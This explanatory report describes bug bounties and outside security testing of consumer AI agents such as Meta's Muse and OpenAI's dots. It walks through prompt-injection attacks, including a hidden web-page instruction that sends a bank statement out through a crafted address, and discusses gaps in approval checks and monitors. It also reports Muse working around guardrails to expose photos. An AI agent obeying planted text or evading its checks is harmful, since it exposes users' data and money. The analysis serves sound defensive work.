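# Bug bounties and outside security review of consumer AI agents

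## Consumer AI agents and the practice of paying outsiders to find flaws

A consumer AI agent is software built on a language model that acts for a private person through their accounts, browser or devices. With the right passwords, it can log in and cancel a subscription, rather than just explain how to do so as a chatbot can. Early products of this kind, such as Lindy and Manus, appeared in 2024 and 2025, according to Hindustan Times' *The keys to your accounts*. The idea reached a mass audience with Muse, which Meta launched on 8 September 2026. Sensor Tower, a market research firm, soon counted more than 3.4 million downloads, according to Mint's *I tried Meta's Muse AI agent*.

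A bug bounty is a standing offer to pay outsiders for flaw reports that meet published rules. Software companies have made such offers since the 1990s, and companies that sell agents now make them too. Meta, for example, published an account of how it secures Muse and offered up to $300,000 to people who could break its security.

### One task: paying a bill

Suppose a user types, "Pay the electricity bill that came this week." The agent searches the inbox, opens the message, follows the link in it to a payment page, fills in the form and pays with a card the user has connected.

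The agent needs access to the inbox to find the bill, but the inbox also holds bank statements, letters from the doctor and password-reset messages, which is far more private data than the chore requires. To read the bill, the agent has to take in text that the user didn't write and can't vouch for, because anybody who knows an email address can send a message to it and anybody can put up a web page. To pay the bill, it needs the power to act with real money. The risk comes from combining all three in one program at the same time, since an agent that could only read strangers' text would have little to leak and nothing to spend. The agent may also be working with nobody watching. Shivam's *Meta Muse and Gemini Spark* explains that Google's agent, Gemini Spark, can keep working while the user's device is switched off.

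Users can reduce the risk somewhat by limiting an agent's access. The reporter who tested Muse for Mint gave it read-only access to a Gmail account, so it could find a forgotten dentist's bill but couldn't send or delete anything. On a separate shopping task, Muse loaded the checkout page and suggested Link, a payment service that gives the shop a one-time card number instead of the real one. The reporter declined, took over the browser and typed in the card number.

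Some mishaps involve no attacker. Matt Robb, a YouTuber, complained that his Muse agent had given his home address to a stranger while selling his things on Facebook Marketplace. Engadget's *Don't let the adorable AI agents fool you* reports that he later realized he had clicked "allow always" when he meant to allow one message, and the agent had sent the address to everyone who made an offer. Bug bounties deal mainly with the first of two worries that security expert Hed Kovetz describes in CBS News' *Should you trust personal AI agents with your money and data*: that someone will exploit an agent, and that the agent will exceed its orders unprompted.

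### Prompt injection

Prompt injection means planting text in something the agent reads, such as a web page or email, so that the agent follows it as if its user had written it. In the chore above, a criminal might send a convincing bill containing an instruction for the agent to pay a different account or enclose the latest bank statement. The instruction can be invisible to a human reader. The criminal doesn't need to touch the user's computer or learn a password, because the agent already has the necessary access.

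Prompt injection resembles an attack programmers already know, SQL injection, and the resemblance can mislead them. David C of the United Kingdom's National Cyber Security Centre warns colleagues against the comparison in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*. Many websites keep their records in a database and query it in a language called SQL. If a site pastes a visitor's text straight into a query, the visitor can type SQL and the database will run it. Programmers can reliably prevent this by sending the command and the visitor's text separately, so the database never treats the text as a command, whatever it contains.

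A language model has no such separation. The company's instructions, the user's request and the body of the email reach it as one stream of tokens (words or pieces of words), and the model predicts which token comes next. Developers can label the email as data, or train the model to give more weight to the user's words. David C thinks these measures are worthwhile but impose a distinction that the underlying technology lacks, and he doubts that anyone will ever fix prompt injection as programmers fixed SQL injection. He wants designers to assume that the model can be fooled and to use ordinary software to limit what it can do. He passes on the rule that a model reading a party's text should have only that party's privileges. Applied strictly, this rule would stop the agent from paying any bill that arrived by email, since the company that sent the bill has no right to spend the user's money.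 Designers would have to relax the rule, probably by having the agent ask the user to approve the payment, and security would then depend heavily on whether the user reads the request.

Attacks on agents also differ from ordinary bugs because their results vary. Most programs fail in the same way when given the same input in the same state. But a language model usually picks each token by a weighted draw, and an agent's surroundings change, so planted text that fails once may work later. If an attack has an independent 1% chance of success on each try, a researcher who tries it twenty times has about an 80% chance of seeing no successes. A criminal who sends it to a thousand users of the same agent can expect ten.

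This fits poorly with how companies handle reports. Sophos' *Bug bounties in the Mythos era*, a security company's review of its own bounty, states the usual standard that a claim nobody can reproduce should not enter the process. A fair test for prompt injection has to count successes over many tries, and so does any test of the fix.

### How a bug bounty runs

The company first writes rules that set a scale of rewards and the scope, meaning the systems, attacks and harms for which it will accept reports. It usually adds a safe harbour, a promise not to take legal or account action against researchers who follow the rules. Without one, a prosecutor may see little difference between a researcher who breaks into a system to help its owner and a thief. The company also decides who can take part. For *The platformization of cybersecurity*, Plantin and Hurel (2025) interviewed thirteen people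 who run bounties and found both public programs, open to any researcher, and private ones that researchers join by invitation.

A researcher who finds a flaw sends the company a report with steps to reproduce it. Someone then triages the reports, sorting them by whether they are real, new and serious. Most reports fail this triage. Since December 2017, Sophos has received 7,091 submissions and paid for 1,343 of them, or 19%. The managers who spoke to Plantin and Hurel complained of "noise", meaning duplicates, out-of-scope reports and raw output from scanning tools. Language models have increased this noise. Sophos describes a report so vivid that engineers spent part of a weekend on it before discovering that it was entirely fabricated.

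Once a company accepts a finding as valid, meaning a real flaw within scope, the bounty's manager has to find the colleague responsible for fixing it, who may not be pleased. One manager told Plantin and Hurel about reporting an unprotected internal document and hearing back that it didn't matter, because "people don't have the link".

Companies pay for each flaw according to its severity, and someone who finds none earns nothing, however long they search. Some companies pay after confirming a flaw, others after fixing it. The advertised maximum is a poor guide to what most finders get. Sophos offered up to $80,000 in 2025, but the largest reward it lists for that year is $8,000, and the average over the life of the program is about $447 per paid flaw. In *Bounty Everything*, Ellis and Stevens describe the work as piecework, with terms that vary greatly between companies.

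The last step is publication, though it doesn't always happen. Researchers want to describe what they found because it builds their reputations. Companies want time to fix the product and let customers install the fix, so the two sides negotiate a delay, often around ninety days. In private programs the researcher has most likely signed a non-disclosure agreement, Plantin and Hurel note, and the public may never hear of the flaw.

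A case from 2020 illustrates nearly all of these stages. Late on 4 May, researchers at Code White, a German security company, reported a flaw in a Sophos firewall. Sophos reproduced it within fourteen hours and released a first fix on 5 May. On 16 May a researcher reported a possible way around the fix. Sophos released a second fix on 21 May and built a repair into new versions in June and July. Code White published its account, in coordination with Sophos, on 13 July. The case shows outsiders checking a fix as well as finding the original flaw, but Sophos chose it to show its program at its best, so it doesn't indicate the typical speed.

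### From Netscape to the platforms

The oldest offer to reward outsiders for finding flaws was a 1983 advertisement in which Hunter & Ready promised a Volkswagen Beetle to anyone who found a bug in its operating system, VRTX. The company also told readers not to expect a car in the driveway, because the system had no bugs. Fisher (2021), in *Lawyers, Bugs, and Money*, found few imitators before 1995.

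In September 1995, Ian Goldberg and David Wagner showed how to break the encryption in Netscape's Navigator web browser in 25 seconds. Within days, an internet provider in Berkeley offered a reward for further flaws in software that its makers advertised as secure (sameer, 1995, *Community ConneXion Offers Reward for Exposing Encryption Flaws*). It didn't need the software companies' agreement. In October, Netscape launched its own "Bugs Bounty" for the test version of Navigator 2.0. According to Newsbytes' *Netscape Offers Rewards To "Bug Catchers"* (1995), it paid $1,000 for a severe security bug and gave merchandise for lesser ones, but rewarded only the first person to report each bug. Netscape also had the final say on which bugs were severe (Associated Press, *Bag A Bad Bug For Bucks*), as companies still do today.

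Little came of it for nine years. In 2004 the Mozilla Foundation, which makes the Firefox browser, began paying $500 for critical security bugs. In *Program harnesses power of the open source community to identify security vulnerabilities*, Mozilla asked its users to donate to the fund. By then there were also middlemen such as iDefense, which bought flaws from researchers and reported them to the software's makers, while giving its own subscribers early warning. One argument for paying was that criminals already did, and another was that unpaid people keep quiet about what they find. Charlie Miller told Fisher that he once prepared two attacks on Apple's Safari browser for a hacking contest, learned that he could win only once, and kept the second to himself for a year. It still worked at the next contest, and he won again.

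Google, Facebook and Microsoft started their own bug bounty programs around 2010. Running one took a lot of work, and Fisher (2021), in *Uprising in the Valley*, traces how platforms such as HackerOne and Bugcrowd emerged to receive and sort reports for other companies. In 2016 the United States Department of Defense invited hackers to attack some of its systems under the name "Hack the Pentagon", which made the practice much more respectable. HackerOne's *Security Research Report 2026* (2026) draws on 92,194 valid reports and $89.1 million in payouts. AI is now a regular part of the business, and HackerOne counted 1,121 customer programs with AI in scope in 2025 and a 540% rise in valid reports of prompt injection. HackerOne sells these programs, and without a starting number the 540% rise could represent a small number of reports, but researchers are clearly being paid for finding this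 kind of flaw.

### Five kinds of outside testing

Companies and reporters often use "independently tested" for different arrangements, including bug bounties. A vulnerability disclosure policy gives outsiders an address for reports and rules for making them, but no payment. In a penetration test, a company hires specialists to attack a system for an agreed period and pays for their time whether or not they get in. Red teaming means playing the enemy, and a red-teaming contest sets many attackers on a target under common rules, with prizes and a closing date. In an independent audit, an outside firm reviews a system with agreed access to source code, staff or systems, then writes a report. Contracts vary, so the table gives the usual arrangement.

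| | Who chooses the target | Who sees the inside | Who pays | Who may publish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bug bounty | The company, by setting the scope; researchers choose within it | The company alone, unless the code is public | The company, for each valid finding | The researcher, usually after a fix and by agreement; often nobody in a private program |
| Vulnerability disclosure policy | The finder, within the company's policy | The company alone, unless the code is public | Nobody | The finder, usually after an agreed delay |
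| Penetration test | The company, by contract | The testers, as far as the contract allows | The company, for time spent | The company |
| Red-teaming contest | The organiser, with or without the maker's help | Usually the maker alone | The organiser or sponsors, in prizes | The organiser, under the contest's rules |
| Independent audit | The company and the auditor, by agreement | The auditor, to the agreed depth | Usually the company | The company, or the auditor if the contract allows |

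The column on who sees the inside matters a good deal for agents. A bounty hunter can send an agent a poisoned email and watch what it does, but generally can't read the code that decides when to ask the user for approval, or learn which employees can open the user's files. An auditor might be able to do both. But an audit describes a product only as it stood during the visit, and Sophos fairly points out that bounties provide scrutiny all year. An agent whose maker updates it every week can become very different from the version the auditor examined.

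Most people who connect an inbox to Muse will never read its design or the rules of its bounty, but they will find it reassuring to hear that both exist. That reassurance is partly justified, because the company has given skilled outsiders permission and a reason to prove it wrong. But the company also sets the scope, decides which findings count and has a say in what researchers publish. A bounty can also be marketing, as when Hunter & Ready offered its Volkswagen to sell an operating system. What can a buyer infer when a company publishes a design and invites attacks on it?

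## What a published security design claims

Meta published an account of Muse's security on the day it launched the product. A security design describes how a company separates, checks and limits an agent's parts so that an attack does little harm. It is useful to a buyer only if some observation could prove it wrong. A promise of strong protection is too vague to disprove, but one leaked password would disprove the claim that the agent never holds a password.

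*How We Built Safety Into Muse* (Sheasha, 2026) starts by assuming that someone may already be attacking the agent through the data it reads, which is where David C would want a designer to start. Sheasha is a vice-president at Meta Superintelligence Labs, the unit that built Muse. He and his colleagues gave the agent access to their own inboxes and calendars and let it run unattended, and he concedes that this didn't always go as planned.

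### The parts of Muse

Each user gets a virtual machine (VM), a simulated computer that shares hardware with others but should stay isolated from them. It runs Linux and contains a browser, the user's files and the credentials for any service the user connects. If planted text takes over one person's agent, the attacker should be able to reach only that person's data. However, according to UNN's *Vulnerability was discovered in Meta’s Muse AI agent before launch*, the VMs connect to Meta's infrastructure, so a VM escape (breaking out of the VM into the company's machine) could expose other users and Meta itself. Meta hurried to fix a flaw of this kind just before the launch, as Koebler reported in *Meta Rushed to Fix Muse ‘VM Escape' Vulnerability Immediately Before Launch* (2026).

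Inside the VM, the agent runs in a container, an isolated area within one operating system. A container is a weaker barrier than a VM because it shares the system's kernel, the core program that controls memory, files and devices. The Muse container holds the user's working files, the tools the agent runs and the program that drives the model. More sensitive data is stored outside the container but in the same VM. Sheasha describes this as "two isolated security domains on one box".

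On Linux, "root" is the account that may do anything. An agent that installs software and builds its own tools is more useful with root rights, so Meta allows root, but only inside the container. Linux identifies accounts by number, and it translates the container's root into the number of an ordinary account outside. If the agent found a way to touch a file outside the container, the kernel would treat it as a user with no special rights. To reduce the number of places where a kernel bug could let the agent escape, Meta also blocks some of the requests that programs in the container can make to the kernel. These include io_uring, a fast interface for reading and writing that has a long history of security flaws. The container also lacks the rights to inspect other accounts' programs or reconfigure the network.

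Sheasha uses "host" for the part of the VM outside the container, which can confuse readers because engineers also use the word for the physical machine underneath. A container escape takes an attacker only into the rest of that user's VM, so it harms one person, whereas a VM escape could harm a great many.

Meta runs its security services outside the container because text from strangers arrives inside it. One service, hatch-safety (Hatch is Meta's internal name for Muse), uses a separate set of models and classifiers to check everything that goes into or comes out of the main model. A classifier is a program that sorts its input into categories, in this case suspicious or not. Hatch-safety looks for signs of prompt injection, among other dangers. The main model has also been trained to recognise prompt injection.

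Sheasha also says that the agent doesn't see real credentials. According to AI Central's *Zuckerberg’s Persistent Assistant*, a separate program keeps passwords and access tokens in storage that the model can't read and gives the agent stand-ins. When a user connects an email account, the email company typically issues a token, a string of characters that lets software use the account without the password. The agent puts a stand-in string in its request for new mail, and Muse swaps in the real token as the request leaves. The email company wouldn't recognise a stolen stand-in. The swap has to depend on the request's destination, because otherwise Muse would send the real token to any server the agent contacted. Payments through Link follow the same principle and keep the real card number from the agent, as Wheatley explains in *Meta debuts its 'secure by design' personal AI agent Muse* (2026).

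All the agent's outgoing traffic passes through Sentinel, a component that checks it and asks the user for approval where needed. Sheasha says the agent can't override Sentinel. Punto Informatico's *Meta Muse* reports that Muse asks before it sends an email or buys something.

An approval offers little protection if the agent can interfere with it. A fooled agent could describe a payment to a criminal as the electricity bill if it wrote the request, or report a refusal as an approval if it relayed the answer. So if the agent can't override Sentinel, the user's answer must reach Sentinel by a route the model can't alter. This fits Punto Informatico's account, in which Muse receives permission from Sentinel once the user has approved. Ideally, Sentinel would also write the request from the outgoing message itself, so that the user sees the true recipient and amount.

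### One malicious page

Suppose a user asks Muse to find a cheap hotel, and a page it opens contains hidden text telling Muse to find the user's latest bank statement and send it to an outside address.

The design should let the page load, because the user asked the agent to read strangers' pages. The hidden text then enters the model's input along with the room prices. Hatch-safety should flag the text, and if it doesn't, the model's training should lead the model to ignore the instruction. Both defences work by recognising patterns, so both will sometimes miss such instructions.

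If they do miss, the agent searches the inbox. Isolation doesn't prevent this, because the mail belongs to this user, the container is allowed to access it, and the stand-in token works as well for a malicious search as for a legitimate one. Hiding the credential protects the password, but the agent can still reach everything the password opens.

The planted text might also ask for the token itself, but the agent has only the stand-in to give away. It might tell the agent to run a program that attacks the container, but the program's lack of kernel rights should stop it. If the program got through anyway, the VM should limit the damage to one user.

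The attacker still has to get the bank statement out. If the agent tries to email it, Sentinel should hold the message and ask the user, who will presumably notice that a hotel search doesn't require a bank statement. But an agent can also send data out by opening a web page, because a web address can contain text and the server records the addresses it receives. Sentinel can't ask the user about every page in a hotel search, so it has to identify the bad request among hundreds of good ones without the user's help. For data theft, this looks like the hardest job in the design.

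The layers are also less independent than a diagram of them would suggest. If the classifiers and Sentinel each missed one attack in ten, together they would miss one in a hundred only if their failures were independent. But hatch-safety and the credential store share a kernel with the container, and Punto Informatico places Sentinel inside the same VM, so one serious kernel flaw could let an attacker reach all of them at once.

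### Six claims and what would refute them

Meta's prose contains at least six separate claims, and a finding against one may leave the others standing.

| Claim | What would refute it | Could an outsider with an ordinary account test it? |
|---|---|---|
| Containment: code in the container can't reach the rest of the VM | Code that the agent runs reads or changes something outside the container | Yes, in the tester's own VM |
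| Control of outgoing actions: everything passes through Sentinel, and the agent can't override it | Data reaches an outside server without passing Sentinel, or an action goes ahead without the approval it needs | Largely. The tester can watch what arrives at a server of their own, but can't read Sentinel's rules |
| Secrecy of credentials: the agent never sees the real ones | A real password, token or card number turns up in the agent's text or files | Yes, with the tester's own accounts |
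| Detection of injection: the classifiers identify attempts | A miss rate higher than the one Meta claims, once it claims one | Partly. The tester can count successful attacks, but can't tell which defence stopped the others |
| Separation between users: one user's agent can't reach another's data | One account reads or changes something in another's VM | Partly, with two accounts that the tester owns |
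| Limits on Meta's own access | An employee reads a user's data against the rules | No |

Containment is easier to test in Muse than in many cloud products. Users share the VM with their agent and can ask it to write and run code, so a researcher with a free account starts inside the container, where an attacker who had fooled the agent would be.

The claim about credentials is best read as covering only the secrets that a user has deposited with Muse. Emails can also contain secrets that work as credentials, such as password-reset links and the one-time passcodes that banks send, and the user depends on a filter to recognise them. Meta evidently saw this problem, because Muse has filters that redact passcodes from email. eWEEK's *Meta Muse $300,000 Bug Bounty Security Flaw Explained* reports a flaw in these filters.

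Detection is the weakest of the six claims, though it may well be a useful defence. A classifier would "identify" attempts whether it caught half of all injections or 99.9% of them. Sheasha expects mistakes to be "much less frequent" because of the safety systems, but gives no rate and names no point of comparison. A researcher who fools the agent once has found a flaw worth reporting without contradicting anything Meta said. The claim about Sentinel is much stronger because it allows no exceptions, but it leaves room for dispute about which actions need approval. AI Central relays a Reuters report that some employees testing Muse saw it work around guardrails and expose personal iCloud photos. Whether that counts against Sentinel depends on what its rules told it to stop.

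To test the separation between users, a researcher can open two accounts and try to get from one to the other, but doesn't choose which of Meta's machines the accounts run on. A researcher who reached the underlying machine could find strangers' data there, so they would need to know in advance what Meta permits.

### Who at Meta can read the data

AI Central reports that in the launch version, company policy rather than encryption keeps Meta's employees out of users' data. Access therefore remains technically possible. According to Punto Informatico, Meta intends to offer a Confidential VM by the end of the year, with encryption that would shut out even its own employees. Meta would have little reason to build one if the existing VM already did this.

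Sheasha writes that the VM is the main store for what users put into Muse, but that limited data leaves it for inference and telemetry. Inference, or running the model, happens on machines outside the user's VM, so when the agent reads a bank statement, the relevant text has to travel to those machines. Telemetry is the usage and fault reports that a product sends to its maker. Punto Informatico adds that Meta doesn't use Muse conversations for advertising, but does use interactions to train its models unless the user opts out. Securing the VM would therefore protect users' data only in part, because some of it leaves the VM in normal use.

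A policy can still be worth having. Meta may log every access and dismiss people who break the rule, and most employees have no interest in a stranger's files. But users can't observe any of this, including whether an employee has opened their files, so evidence against the claim would have to come from Meta, a leak or an investigation. Even if every employee follows the policy, an intruder who took over the right employee's account could read whatever that employee could, and a court could order Meta to hand over the same data.

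### Meta's Rule of Two

Ten months before launching Muse, Meta gave developers a rule for exactly this kind of product. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) calls prompt injection an unsolved weakness in all language models. Until researchers can reliably detect and refuse it, an agent should have no more than two of three properties within a session:

- [A] it can process untrustworthy inputs;
- [B] it has access to sensitive systems or private data;
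- [C] it can change things or communicate with the outside.

Paying the electricity bill required all three of [A], [B] and [C]. The worst attacks also need all three, in that order, so removing any one stops the attack. Meta gives the example of an imaginary email assistant. Its designers could let it read only messages from trusted senders, which removes [A]. They could run it in a test environment with no real data, which removes [B]. Or they could let it send mail only to trusted recipients, or only after a person has checked the draft, which restrains [C].

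Muse has all three properties. Under the rule, such an agent should not operate autonomously. At a minimum, it needs supervision through human approval or "another reliable means of validation".

Muse's approval requests for email and purchases meet part of this demand. They don't cover the hotel attack in which the data leaves inside a web address. Meta evidently knew of that route in 2025, because its example of a travel assistant requires human confirmation of every booking and payment and also bars the agent from visiting web addresses it has constructed itself. For traffic that no human reviews, Muse complies only if Sentinel is "reliable", a word the rule doesn't define. If Sentinel runs on fixed code, outsiders can probe for gaps and Meta can close them for good, but if it relies on a language model that reads the same planted text, it has the same weakness that made the rule necessary.

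Standing permissions further reduce human supervision. The seller whose agent gave out his home address had clicked "allow always", after which no human was checking. Meta warned in 2025 that a design can satisfy the rule and still fail because a user blindly confirms a warning. It also named a use that would be hard to fit into the rule, a background process in which asking a human is disruptive or ineffective. An always-on personal agent is largely a process of this kind. Meta proposed further research into automated overseers to address the problem.

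Meta's definition of "session" is also a problem, because it covers only a single context window, the text that a model can use at one time. Muse launches what Sheasha calls swarms of subagents. Each could in principle stay within two properties, with one reading the web and another handling the mail. But if the web reader passes on a summary that still contains a planted instruction, the attack has crossed from one session to another. The same could happen through a file that the agent saves in one session and reads in a later one. Meta recognises the general point, and tells developers to ask whether an attack can still complete the path from [A] to [C].

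### Google's design for Chrome

Google had to solve a different version of the problem because its agent works inside the user's own browser, which is often already logged in to bank, email and shopping accounts. Browsers normally stop one website from reading another's data, but an agent that moves freely between sites can carry data from one to another. *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* (Parker, 2025) describes several defences, two of which have no clear counterpart in what Meta has said about Muse.

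One is a second model, the User Alignment Critic, which checks each action the main model proposes against what the user asked for. The critic sees only a description of the action, not the web page, so text planted in the page can't reach it directly. In the hotel example, the main model might propose opening the user's bank, and the critic should veto this as irrelevant to finding a room. Parker acknowledges that shielding the critic also leaves it with less information. If planted text steered the agent towards an overpriced hotel, the proposed action would still be booking a hotel, and a critic that hasn't seen the page would have little basis for rejecting it.

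The other is a limit on which sites the agent may use during a task. A gating function, also shielded from web content, sorts sites into those the agent may only read and those where it may also click and type. Anything the agent learns can then reach only the second group. This is a stronger promise than detection, since it would hold even if planted text had completely taken over the agent, as long as the gate chose the sites well. But Parker adds that the first version is simpler and tracks only the sites where the agent may act. The limit on reading, which would keep irrelevant private data away from the model, was still only planned in December 2025.

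Chrome also uses fixed code to deal directly with the web-address problem. The code restricts the addresses that the model composes to ones already known to be public, so an address containing somebody's bank balance is unlikely to be allowed. Fixed code also makes the agent ask before it visits certain sensitive sites, such as banks. For purchases and messages, Parker says only that the agent "will try to pause" and get permission. An unconfirmed purchase, though embarrassing for Google, would therefore not quite contradict the published claim.

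Google attacks its own agent with automatically generated malicious sites and measures the attack success rate, the share of attempts that achieve their goal. Parker doesn't report the rate. He also doesn't say what Google does with the contents of the pages the agent reads, how long it keeps them or which employees can see them. He does expect outsiders to be able to audit the site limits within the browser. This is an advantage over Sentinel, which runs on Meta's computers.

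### OpenAI's design for Dots

OpenAI launched its own always-on agents, called dots, on 29 September 2026, three weeks after Muse. They run on its GPT-6 Astra model, according to CBS News' *Sam Altman unveils "dots," OpenAI's new AI personal agent*. OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) describes a design similar in outline to Muse's, with a separate computer for each dot, rules that users can write, and a separate check before a dot acts. Chrome's design specifies whether its critic reads the same untrusted text as the agent it checks, and the same question applies to OpenAI's check.

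Dots differ most clearly from Muse in what they do when they have no assigned task. They keep researching through the user's connected apps, but they can only read. They can't send messages, change anything in an app or control the browser, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI's Dots explained*. In the terms of Meta's rule, OpenAI has removed property [C] when a human is least likely to be watching. The restriction doesn't apply to assigned work, which a dot may also pursue alone for hours.

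At launch, OpenAI said that changing passwords and permanently deleting data would require the user's explicit consent, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI takes on Meta with always-on Dots agent in enterprise AI push*. By December, according to OpenAI help pages described in Xcelcor's *ChatGPT dots can now sign in to websites for you* (2026), users had to take over and carry out the most sensitive actions themselves, such as transferring money. This is safer than an approval request because the user sees the bank's own page rather than only a description written by some part of the system.

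The controls on signing in are looser. Since 2 December a dot can log in to websites with saved passwords once the user approves. OpenAI says the model never sees the password when the dot uses the password manager 1Password. The user approves the login once, and the dot then stays signed in until the website ends the session. If the dot reads a malicious page two days later, it may still be signed in, and only the checks on individual actions could prevent it from misusing the account. OpenAI says its defences against injection reduce the risk but "do not eliminate it". It has also described an address check for its agents in general, much like Chrome's, that lets them automatically fetch only pages that an independent crawler has already found on the public web.

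Xcelcor reports that OpenAI hasn't published a list of the websites where dots can sign in. Xcelcor also found no help page on removing a login from ChatGPT's own password manager. Users can't view or delete a dot's individual memories, so someone who suspects that one contains planted text has no direct way to check.

OpenAI's promises about staff access are more specific for businesses than for people on personal plans. In August it previewed a system that looks for misuse while restricting employees' access to the underlying content. Help Net Security's *OpenAI previews privacy-focused system for detecting AI misuse* (2026) describes it as an offer for eligible customers who build on OpenAI's models. People on personal plans can opt out of having a dot's work used for training, but they can't tell from this who at OpenAI can open the dot's computer.

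## What researchers are invited to break

An outsider with an ordinary account could test several of Meta's claims about Muse. But few researchers will spend weeks on an attack that nobody pays for, or that might lead to a lawsuit. A bounty's rules specify which flaws earn money, what proof the company wants and how far researchers may go, so two companies with equally weak agents can receive very different reports if their rules differ.

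Meta first ran its bounty for Muse as a private program within its wider bug bounty, then opened it to anyone on launch day. OpenAI (2026) started a public Safety Bug Bounty in March, alongside its older bounty for conventional security flaws. Also in March, Eddings (2026) announced in *0DIN Expands* that 0DIN would start buying flaws in agents. Mozilla set up 0DIN in 2024 to pay for flaws in other companies' AI models.

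| | Muse | OpenAI's Safety Bug Bounty | 0DIN's program for agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts | Security flaws, including prompt injection that affects a single user | Prompt injection that makes an agent do harm or leak private data; some other kinds of misuse | Prompt injection that makes any of 29 products leak or alter private data, or run code |
| Excludes | Denial of service, spam, deceiving people, attacks on hardware | Jailbreaks (getting a model to produce forbidden content) | Attacks in which the victim has to paste in the attacker's prompt |
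| Proof | A security or privacy risk, shown on test accounts | The injection works at least 50% of the time | Clear steps and evidence of harm |
| Highest reward | $300,000, or $130,000 for prompt injection against one user | $7,500 for flaws in agents | Depends on the harm, how the attack arrives and how many products it affects |
| Who may take part | Almost anyone aged 14 or over | Anyone may apply | Researchers submit findings through 0DIN's website |

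### How Meta prices flaws in Muse

Meta's highest reward is for a VM escape, according to UNN. That makes sense, since a single escape could harm many people. The maximum of $130,000 for prompt injection is more surprising, since it requires only one victim. Meta's *Payout guidelines*, as of August 2026, set the same maximum for taking over someone's Facebook or Instagram account. Meta evidently considers a hijacked agent about as bad as a stolen account, which seems right for an agent that can read the user's inbox.

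In the same guidelines, Meta offers up to $130,000 for reaching a user's private content but only up to $5,000 for "prompt smuggling". It doesn't define the term there, but people usually mean disguising an instruction to get it past a filter. If Meta applies this scale to Muse, the maximum reward for only getting an instruction past the classifiers would be a twenty-sixth of the maximum for making the agent hand over someone's mail. Researchers therefore have little reason to measure how often the classifiers fail, which is unfortunate because Sheasha didn't give a rate either. They can earn more by looking for one complete route from a planted instruction to a theft.

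All these figures are maximums. Meta deducts money for mitigating factors, and its staff decide how much. According to Meta's scope rules of April 2026, the smallest reward is $500, and normally only the first person to report a flaw gets paid. Meta decides whether a report is a duplicate and doesn't have to show the researcher the earlier one. It may still pay a second researcher who shows that a flaw has survived the fix or is worse than Meta thought.

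Meta wrote its general exclusions largely for social networks, and some of them fit agents badly. For example, it normally rejects reports of "content injection" because posting content is a core feature of Facebook. With an agent, the attack begins with posted text, so a researcher has to show what the agent did after reading it.

The exclusion of social engineering (deceiving people) is harder to apply. Suppose planted text leads Muse to propose a payment to a criminal, with a plausible explanation, and the user approves it. Meta could treat this as a flaw in the approval request or as an ordinary case of a user being deceived. Meta knows that users may approve such requests blindly, but researchers can't know beforehand whether demonstrating the problem will earn them a bounty. 0DIN's rule is clearer. Eddings accepts attacks that rely on deception if the victim's action looks legitimate,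 but pays less for them.

Meta also excludes attacks on firmware and hardware, though it offers to help researchers report them to its suppliers. A VM's isolation depends partly on the processor, so an escape through a processor flaw could expose users without qualifying for the $300,000.

Meta supplies setup guides and vetted testing materials to researchers in its invitation-only track for Private Processing, a WhatsApp system that handles users' data in a trusted execution environment (a hardware-protected area that even the machine's operator isn't supposed to be able to read). Researchers who attack Muse without such materials have to rely on the published design and on experiments.

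### OpenAI's split between safety and security

When OpenAI launched its first bounty in 2023, with rewards of up to $20,000, it excluded problems with how its models behave. TechRadar's *OpenAI will give researchers up to 20k for finding security flaws* quotes its reason: "they are not individual, discrete bugs that can be directly fixed." The Safety Bug Bounty relaxes that exclusion. Besides hijacked agents, it covers agents that do forbidden things on OpenAI's own website at scale, and other harmful actions if the harm is plausible and material.

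For flaws outside its listed categories, OpenAI still wants a direct path to harm and "actionable, discrete remediation steps". Nobody can supply such steps for the weakness David C described, which is that a language model doesn't separate instructions from data. A researcher can be paid for finding one instance of this weakness, but probably not for showing how general it is.

OpenAI's exclusion of jailbreaks matters less to someone deciding whether to connect an inbox, because the user is the attacker in a jailbreak but the victim in prompt injection. Microsoft makes a similar distinction and typically pays nothing for prompt injection that has no security impact on anyone except the attacker. But because of these exclusions, the public programs reveal little about what a malicious user could get an agent to do to other people. OpenAI looks for some dangerous jailbreaks in private campaigns.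 For one on biological risks, it chooses among applicants and requires them to sign a non-disclosure agreement.

A more worrying exclusion for users is that Microsoft typically doesn't reward reports about categories of flaw for which it is already investigating broad mitigations. This saves it from paying hundreds of people for reporting the same known weakness. But users remain exposed during the investigation, and researchers lose their financial reason to find out how serious the exposure is.

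OpenAI's split between safety and security also affects pay. Quinn reported in the technology publication Digit that the safety program would pay up to $7,500 for flaws in agents, while the security program paid up to $100,000. A researcher who finds that an attacker could steal a bank statement through a planted instruction could earn far less than one who finds a bug in OpenAI's servers that exposes the same statement. OpenAI's teams can move a report from one program to the other, so $7,500 may not always be the limit.

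Still, Meta's $130,000 is about seventeen times as much as OpenAI's reward. Google's was closer to OpenAI's in December 2025, when it offered up to $20,000 for breaching the security boundaries of Chrome's agent. Anyone with a new idea for hijacking agents has a good reason to try it on Muse first. If Muse attracts more reports than its competitors, the larger reward may be part of the reason.

In November 2026 OpenAI raised the rewards in its security program. The midpoints of the ranges for medium, high and critical flaws more than quadrupled on average, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses* (2026). Before bonuses, a critical flaw in a core product such as ChatGPT can earn up to $30,000, and an exceptional one can still earn up to $100,000. Under the old rewards, the company Parameter Labs received only $5,000 for a flaw that let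 it read private chats, according to Punto Informatico's *OpenAI aumenta i premi per la scoperta delle vulnerabilità*.

The advertised $172,000 is $100,000 with three bonuses. Punto Informatico gives 30% for a flaw in a recent feature and 15% for a high-quality report. OpenAI's exact total of $171,925 implies another 15% for a researcher in the top tier of its loyalty scheme, because the bonuses multiply:

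$100,000 × 1.30 × 1.15 × 1.15 = $171,925.

OpenAI's other example is a more useful guide. Clubic's *Jusqu'à 172 000 dollars pour découvrir une faille dans ChatGPT* reports that the reward for a flaw that lets an attacker take over a ChatGPT account with one click would rise from $6,500 to $51,577. The new figure is $30,000 plus the same three bonuses. Assuming that the lowest loyalty tier adds nothing, a newcomer who sent a high-quality report about an older feature would get about $34,500, still more than five times the old reward.

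The bonus for recent features should draw researchers towards code that few people have tested. But an old feature can become risky when OpenAI connects it to a new agent, and the researcher who notices might not get the bonus.

OpenAI also announced that it would work with Cathedral Systems, an outside security company. TechRadar's *'Traditional cyber defenses alone are no longer sufficient'* describes researchers from both companies testing OpenAI's infrastructure together. This is closer to a penetration test than a bounty, and OpenAI's staff can presumably show Cathedral's researchers things that a bounty hunter would have to guess.

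### Buying flaws in other companies' agents

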